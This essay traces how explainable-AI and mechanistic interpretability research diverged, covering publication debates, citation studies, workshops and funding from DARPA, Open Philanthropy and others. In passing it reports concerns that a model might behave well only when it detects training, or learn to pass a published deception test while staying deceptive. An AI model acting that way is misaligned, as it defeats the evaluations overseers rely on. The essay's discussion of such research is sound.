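Even without outside reviewers, Anthropic's researchers checked their work against a random baseline in 2023. A more lasting problem is that the field never agreed on how to check its experiments. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a 2026 ACL paper by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, gives the example of two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their different methods prevented a proper comparison. Lan and colleagues think such inconsistencies help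 explain why people who build medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of the field's findings. They want researchers to develop guidelines together through continuous review.

### The argument for keeping results private

Some safety researchers had a principled reason to avoid academic publication. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that these researchers feared interpretability research would make AI systems more capable, and therefore more dangerous, before anyone knew how to make them safe.

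One danger is that someone who understands why a network works may see how to build a better one. Interpretability tools can also speed up ordinary development by quickly showing engineers whether a change had the intended effect. The risk probably grows as the research improves, because a deep understanding of a model would help both people trying to control it and people trying to make it more powerful.

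Publication is also hard to reverse. A few discoveries are likely to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor findings without harm has learned little about the danger of publishing a major one. Another worry is that if developers train models against a published test for deception, a model may learn to pass it while remaining deceptive in ways the test does not cover.

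Many of the people who raised these concerns wanted to publish selectively. They proposed showing the riskiest results to a few trusted colleagues first, and publishing the rest on a forum, as a preprint or at a conference, depending on the risk. Some hoped for a network of researchers at different organisations who would share results freely among themselves and promise not to use them to build stronger models.

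Others replied that safety research needs many people, and that newcomers cannot build on work they cannot see. Publishing also makes authors explain themselves carefully and exposes their mistakes. If a project is too dangerous to publish, a researcher could usually do more good by choosing a different one.

The language-model architecture H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos) became a test case because its designers had drawn on the induction-head research. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter said that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none, as far as the commenter knew, had contributed to the strongest models. The commenter was not entirely reassured, because a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

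Outside the safety community, improvements to models that came from interpretability could count as a success. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. It recommends looking for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. The most cautious safety researchers wanted to keep such methods private.

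The argument for secrecy explains less of the separation than one might expect. The induction-head report skipped peer review but was on a public website, where some of the people most likely to build a better architecture read it. Skipping review mainly reduced contact with academics who might have criticised the work or pointed out earlier research.

### What the citation data cover

If the two communities ignored each other's papers, their reference lists should show it. Laufer and colleagues used a method that could measure this. They built a network of FAccT papers and all the papers that cited them or that they cited, then had an algorithm sort the papers into groups so as to maximise:

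Q = (1/m) Σ<sub>ij</sub> [A<sub>ij</sub> − k<sub>i</sub><sup>in</sup>k<sub>j</sub><sup>out</sup>/m] δ(c<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>j</sub>)

Here *m* is the number of citations in the network, and A<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if paper *j* cites paper *i* and 0 otherwise. The next term uses the number of citations *i* receives and the number *j* makes to estimate how likely that citation would be by chance. The last symbol, δ, is 1 if both papers are in the same group and 0 if not.

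Suppose a network has 1,000 citations, paper *i* receives 10 of them, and paper *j* makes 20. The chance term is 10 × 20/1,000 = 0.2. Putting the two papers in the same group adds 0.8 to the sum if *j* cites *i* and subtracts 0.2 if it doesn't. A high total therefore means that papers cite their own group much more than expected by chance.

Explainability was one of the ten largest groups, and its most-cited paper introduced LIME. The group was about as large as the one on fairness in machine learning but had weaker links to the other groups. None of the ten was about reverse-engineering networks or risks from advanced AI. This is weak evidence of a split, because the published groups cover conferences only up to 2020, when the Circuits thread had barely begun.

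There is better evidence that human-computer interaction was becoming more inward-looking. Chen (2023), in *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, collected citations to papers published between 2010 and 2020 at CHI and two related conferences. Newer papers received a smaller share of their citations from outside the field's main venues. The trend was similar when Chen counted only citations from the first five years after each paper appeared, so the extra time older papers had to spread does not fully explain it. Chen acknowledges that the share could also fall if the field's own venues were growing faster than others, even while outsiders cited the field more often.

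Research on explanation was divided among several communities before the safety-motivated community had a name. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of interpretability methods, summarises an earlier analysis of 289 core papers and the 12,412 papers that cited them. That analysis found nine research communities, with interpretable machine learning in one and psychological theories of explanation in another, so there was no single XAI community for mechanistic researchers to join.

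None of these studies measures how often XAI and mechanistic interpretability researchers cite each other or write papers together. The method Laufer and colleagues used could measure this for papers from 2018 to 2022. But a fair count would have to include forum posts and Anthropic's web reports, because a search limited to conference papers would miss much of what mechanistic interpretability researchers wrote.

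### BlackboxNLP and the ICML workshops

BlackboxNLP, a workshop first held in November 2018, was the obvious place for the mechanistic community to meet academics who studied language models. Many NLP interpretability researchers had struggled to find an audience until then, but the workshop immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. ACL added a main conference track called "Interpretability and Analysis" in July 2020. When the Circuits team turned to language models in 2021, two venues already had reviewers who knew about probes, attention heads and causal tests.

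In slides for a talk about their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the mechanistic community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP "despite outreach". By their account, mechanistic researchers preferred machine-learning conferences and new workshops of their own. ACL's restrictions on preprints also put some of them off until ACL changed its policy. Those restrictions would have especially annoyed people used to posting results as soon as they had them.

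The first academic conference papers to use the label "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a general machine-learning conference. That year Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit their work to the workshop, even if they disagreed with other approaches to interpretability. The organisers also invited some of them to join a panel about the divide at the 2023 workshop. Nanda conceded that his community had begun trying to publish at machine-learning conferences but not at specialised NLP venues, even though those venues had similar aims and methods.

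The two groups began to meet regularly in 2024, at a new ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda and academics such as Atticus Geiger helped organise it, and the speakers included longstanding NLP interpretability researchers. David Bau helped organise another new workshop that year, in New England. NLP researchers who wanted to talk to the mechanistic community therefore did so largely at events named for mechanistic interpretability.

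Peer review became more common too. In September 2025, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Sharkey and colleagues' survey of open problems. Lan and colleagues then took the question of how to audit mechanistic experiments to an ACL audience. At the 2026 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the posters included work with linear probes, a method long familiar at BlackboxNLP.

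## Who paid for the research

The two communities' funders wanted different things. In August 2016, DARPA requested proposals for AI systems that could explain themselves to their users. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, requested proposals for research that would turn trained networks into algorithms people can read. If funding caused the split, each request should have come before the kind of work it described, and researchers should have changed their questions when they changed funders.

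### DARPA and the end user

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) set the goal of AI systems that end users can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Its examples include an intelligence analyst deciding whether to investigate an activity that an algorithm has flagged, and a test operator deciding how to use an autonomous system in future missions.

DARPA left the choice of technique open. Developers could train networks to learn more recognisable features, build models that people can read directly, or approximate a black box from the outside, as LIME does. The agency was stricter about evaluation. A user had to carry out a task with the system's help while an independent evaluator measured the model's accuracy and how much the explanations helped. The evaluator would also test existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface, as a baseline.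 DARPA expected developers to run automated checks often, try their explanations on online participants perhaps once a month, and run more demanding experiments once a year. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three similar levels of evaluation in 2017.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists four conditions for the experiments. People use the new, explainable system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, or they use a standard system that cannot provide explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts are right 75% of the time with full explanations, 68% with the new system but no explanations, and 70% with the standard system. The explanations add 7 points, but without them the new system is 2 points worse than the standard one, so the net gain is 5. A study without the standard system would overstate the gain as 7 points.

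Gunning created the DARPA programme, and Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated it. They wrote that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. They thought the AI systems of earlier decades had disappointed users partly because "simply summarizing the inner workings of a system" does not explain it well enough. Olah's group, by contrast, most wanted an account of the inner workings.

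DARPA chose eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study the psychology of explanation. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for the programme in fiscal 2018, $18.8 million in 2019, and a request for $26.1 million in 2020. The previous year's budget listed $11.1 million for 2017. The total is about $73 million if Congress granted the whole request, excluding fiscal 2021, when the programme ended.

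By 2021, DARPA-funded researchers had run user studies with about 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them under supervision. At Oregon State University, for example, a team compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. The team suspected that users could not form a coherent picture of the AI because the AI had no coherent model of its own, so the researchers built an agent that had one.

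The psychologists summarised the theories of explanation but could not, as planned, turn them into a computational model to predict which explanations work. DARPA also dropped its plan to test every team on the same problems, because a wider range of problems seemed more valuable. In the final year, the evaluators scored how well each team had designed its user studies. The programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, and that the best teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. They also thought the fears of an AI apocalypse that were common in 2015 no longer looked urgent. Open Philanthropy published its request in the programme's final year.

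DARPA could require user studies only from the teams it funded, and few other teams ran them. Suh and colleagues found that user studies remained rare in XAI papers as a whole.

### Fairness grants and company toolkits

Civilian funders had the people affected by AI in mind as well as its users. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI, with explainability among the topics. That year the European Research Council began funding Fosca Giannotti's project in Pisa on explaining automated decisions. The project, also called XAI, received about €2.5 million.

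IBM, Microsoft and Google released explanation toolkits in 2019. The companies presumably expected customers to want the toolkits, but the releases are weak evidence of demand because IBM and Microsoft gave theirs away. The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues also suggest that many companies wanted explanations without a clear purpose for them.

### Laboratories that paid for circuits

The Circuits work began without a call for proposals. Olah was working at Google when he first tried to explain neurons through their weights, and OpenAI paid for the team that published *Zoom In*. OpenAI's backers included Open Philanthropy, which had granted it $30 million in 2017, and Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. Both funded the laboratory as a whole rather than interpretability specifically.

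Salaried employment suited this research better than a DARPA contract would have, because DARPA ruled out grants, required monthly reports and wanted demonstrations after six and twelve months. Olah and his colleagues would have had nothing to show an intelligence analyst for much of the time they spent studying GoogLeNet's neurons.

Anthropic's investors were closer to the safety community. In May 2021, the company announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI risk. Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part. In April 2022, Anthropic announced another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. About $500 million of it came from FTX and its sister company. In that announcement, Anthropic listed reverse engineering small language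 models among its achievements.

These sums are far larger than the budget of DARPA's programme, but they also had to cover training large models, and Anthropic did not publish how much it spent on Olah's team. The FTX money came too late to fund the team's first results. Elhage and colleagues published their framework in December 2021, and the induction-head report followed in March 2022, a month before Anthropic announced the investment.

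FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Anthropic kept the money, and FTX's administrators later sold the shares to repay creditors. The collapse did more damage to the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund, which had committed about $132 million to a wide range of causes by mid-2022. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy, and many people who had counted on its grants had to look for other support.

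### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy requested proposals from academics, companies and independent researchers, offering up to $1 million over up to two years. Olah wrote the section on interpretability, and Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted it on the Alignment Forum as *Interpretability* because they were running the request. In it, Olah asks for progress towards the ability to "reverse engineer" trained networks, so that auditors can "catch unanticipated safety problems".

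Olah argued again that auditing is needed because tests and human feedback do nothing about problems nobody thinks to look for. In the worst case, a model might behave well only because it detects that it is in training, and pursue different goals afterwards.

His conditions for projects required researchers to translate a network's weights into algorithms that people can understand, and he preferred a rigorous account of one small part to a looser account of the whole. Methods had to be able to find unexpected algorithms and, with enough human effort, plausibly lead to complete understanding. The conditions did not require tests on people. LIME would fail because it doesn't use the network's weights, and TCAV would probably fail because a user has to choose the concept in advance.

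Olah also described what it might mean to understand a network fully:

- **Layer by layer.** Researchers have an explanation of every neuron. If they take the explanations for one layer as correct, the weights show that each neuron in the next layer must detect what they think it does.
- **Weight by weight.** A theory accounts for every weight, as the position of a car's wheels accounts for the weights between GoogLeNet's wheel and car detectors.
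- **By hand.** Researchers understand the network well enough to write a working copy without looking at the original.

By Olah's count, people had reverse-engineered about 30% of GoogLeNet's neurons, far more than in any other network. He called polysemantic neurons a major obstacle to audits. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor will recognise bias. It is much less clear what to conclude when a polysemantic neuron for wheels, women and trees excites another for cars, nurses and waterfalls.

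| | DARPA, 2016 | Open Philanthropy, 2021 (interpretability) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would use the result | An analyst, operator or other end user | An auditor looking for unexpected dangers |
| What researchers had to produce | A working system that explains its decisions | An account of the algorithm in a network's weights |
| What counted as success | Users understand the system and do better at their task | A step towards understanding a whole network |
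| Money | About $73 million for fiscal 2017 to 2020, part of it only requested | $14.5 million in April 2022, shared with other kinds of safety research |

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists a total of $14,459,002 for 24 named recipients, six of whom worked on interpretability. An equal division would have given those six about $3.6 million together, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the individual amounts. By March 2024, it had raised the total to $15,700,072 and added Surya Ganguli of Stanford to the interpretability group.

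The best early example of the kind of result Olah wanted was funded outside this request. In a 2022 study at Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded separately, Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small picks out an indirect object. They checked the circuit they found against the model's own answers, whereas a DARPA team would have had to check whether it helped a user.

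Smaller sums brought in newcomers. The Long-Term Future Fund made grants to individuals. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the MATS training programme and gave £10,540 to Catherine Brewer to support a student-scale AI safety hub in Oxford. Some people started without waiting for a grant. Evan Murphy, who commented on Olah's section, was already trying to reproduce results from the Circuits thread. He posted directions to the code because it had taken him a long time to find.

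### Did the money cause the split?

On the safety side, Open Philanthropy was backing an existing line of research. Olah had been working on circuits for about three years when the foundation published his section, in which he told applicants to use the Circuits thread as a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have a better claim to have made the research possible, because they paid for several years of work that had no product and no obvious place in academia, but the people they hired already wanted to do it.

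DARPA came closer to creating a research direction, though it did not invent explainable AI. Its call for proposals cites LIME, earlier visualizations of neural networks and the 2006 paper *Building explainable artificial intelligence systems*. DARPA added a large programme that required machine-learning researchers to work with psychologists and test their systems on people. Few of them were doing this before, and the low share of XAI papers with user tests suggests that few would have started without the requirement.

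Although DARPA focused on users, some of its researchers also studied the inside of the network. Charles River Analytics, one of the eleven teams, probed a network's internal representations for concepts that people use, then ran experiments with each concept present or absent to build a causal model of its effect. This part of the work resembles research that the safety community would have recognised. The team then turned the causal model into a story that explains the decision to a user step by step, which Olah's conditions did not require.

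David Bau received money from both DARPA's XAI programme and Open Philanthropy. In his 2018 work on GAN dissection, he found neurons in an image generator that produce particular objects, such as trees, and switched them off to see whether the objects disappeared. The paper thanks the DARPA programme for support. In April 2022, Bau was among Open Philanthropy's interpretability recipients, and Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern University another $562,128 over two years for his research on large language models. Under both funders, he looked for the parts of a network that cause a behaviour. Open Philanthropy also supported him in the year that Nanda's guide classed his ROME paper as non-mechanistic, so its funding extended beyond the community's social boundary.

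Other names on the list also show that people could cross between funders, although one list is not enough to tell how often they did. Ruth Fong of Princeton was known for an attribution method that finds which part of a photograph a network needs. Money for other kinds of safety research went to Yoav Artzi, who had doubts about how new some of the newcomers' findings were, and to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the 2022 critique of inner interpretability. Open Philanthropy also funded Dan Klein, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, which had a DARPA team.

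DARPA funded explanations for operators and guarantees about behaviour through separate programmes, a division that did not come from Olah's circle. It described the second programme, Assured Autonomy, as an outgrowth of XAI that would "guarantee safety properties in uncertain environments". Assured Autonomy relied on methods such as formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system will behave as required. For 2020, DARPA requested $25.6 million for it, almost as much as for XAI. The separate funding is more consistent with the view that the two communities were asking different questions than with the view that only habit kept them apart.

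DARPA's call for proposals was public, and a LessWrong post, *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, shared it on a forum where many readers worried about advanced AI. A researcher who wanted to reverse-engineer a network could have applied, but would also have had to promise an interface and a user study.

I think funding widened the split more than it started it. Each funder let its researchers work for years without having to meet the other community's criteria for success, and the training programmes then brought in people who had known only one of the two communities.

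### Funders in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic funding for research on the internals of models has grown, and funders have become more specific about its purpose. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, and several of its 21 areas concerned interpretability. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, according to the listing *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. Olah had included deception among his questions of particular interest in 2021, but he also accepted general progress in understanding networks, whereas Schmidt Sciences asked for work aimed at deception.

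Anthropic and Google DeepMind still fund their own interpretability teams. Public funding has also shifted towards studying the internals of neural networks. In 2019, the National Science Foundation funded explainability as part of fairness research. In 2024, it awarded $9 million to a project led by Bau at Northeastern that lets academics inspect and alter the activations of models too large to run on their own computers.
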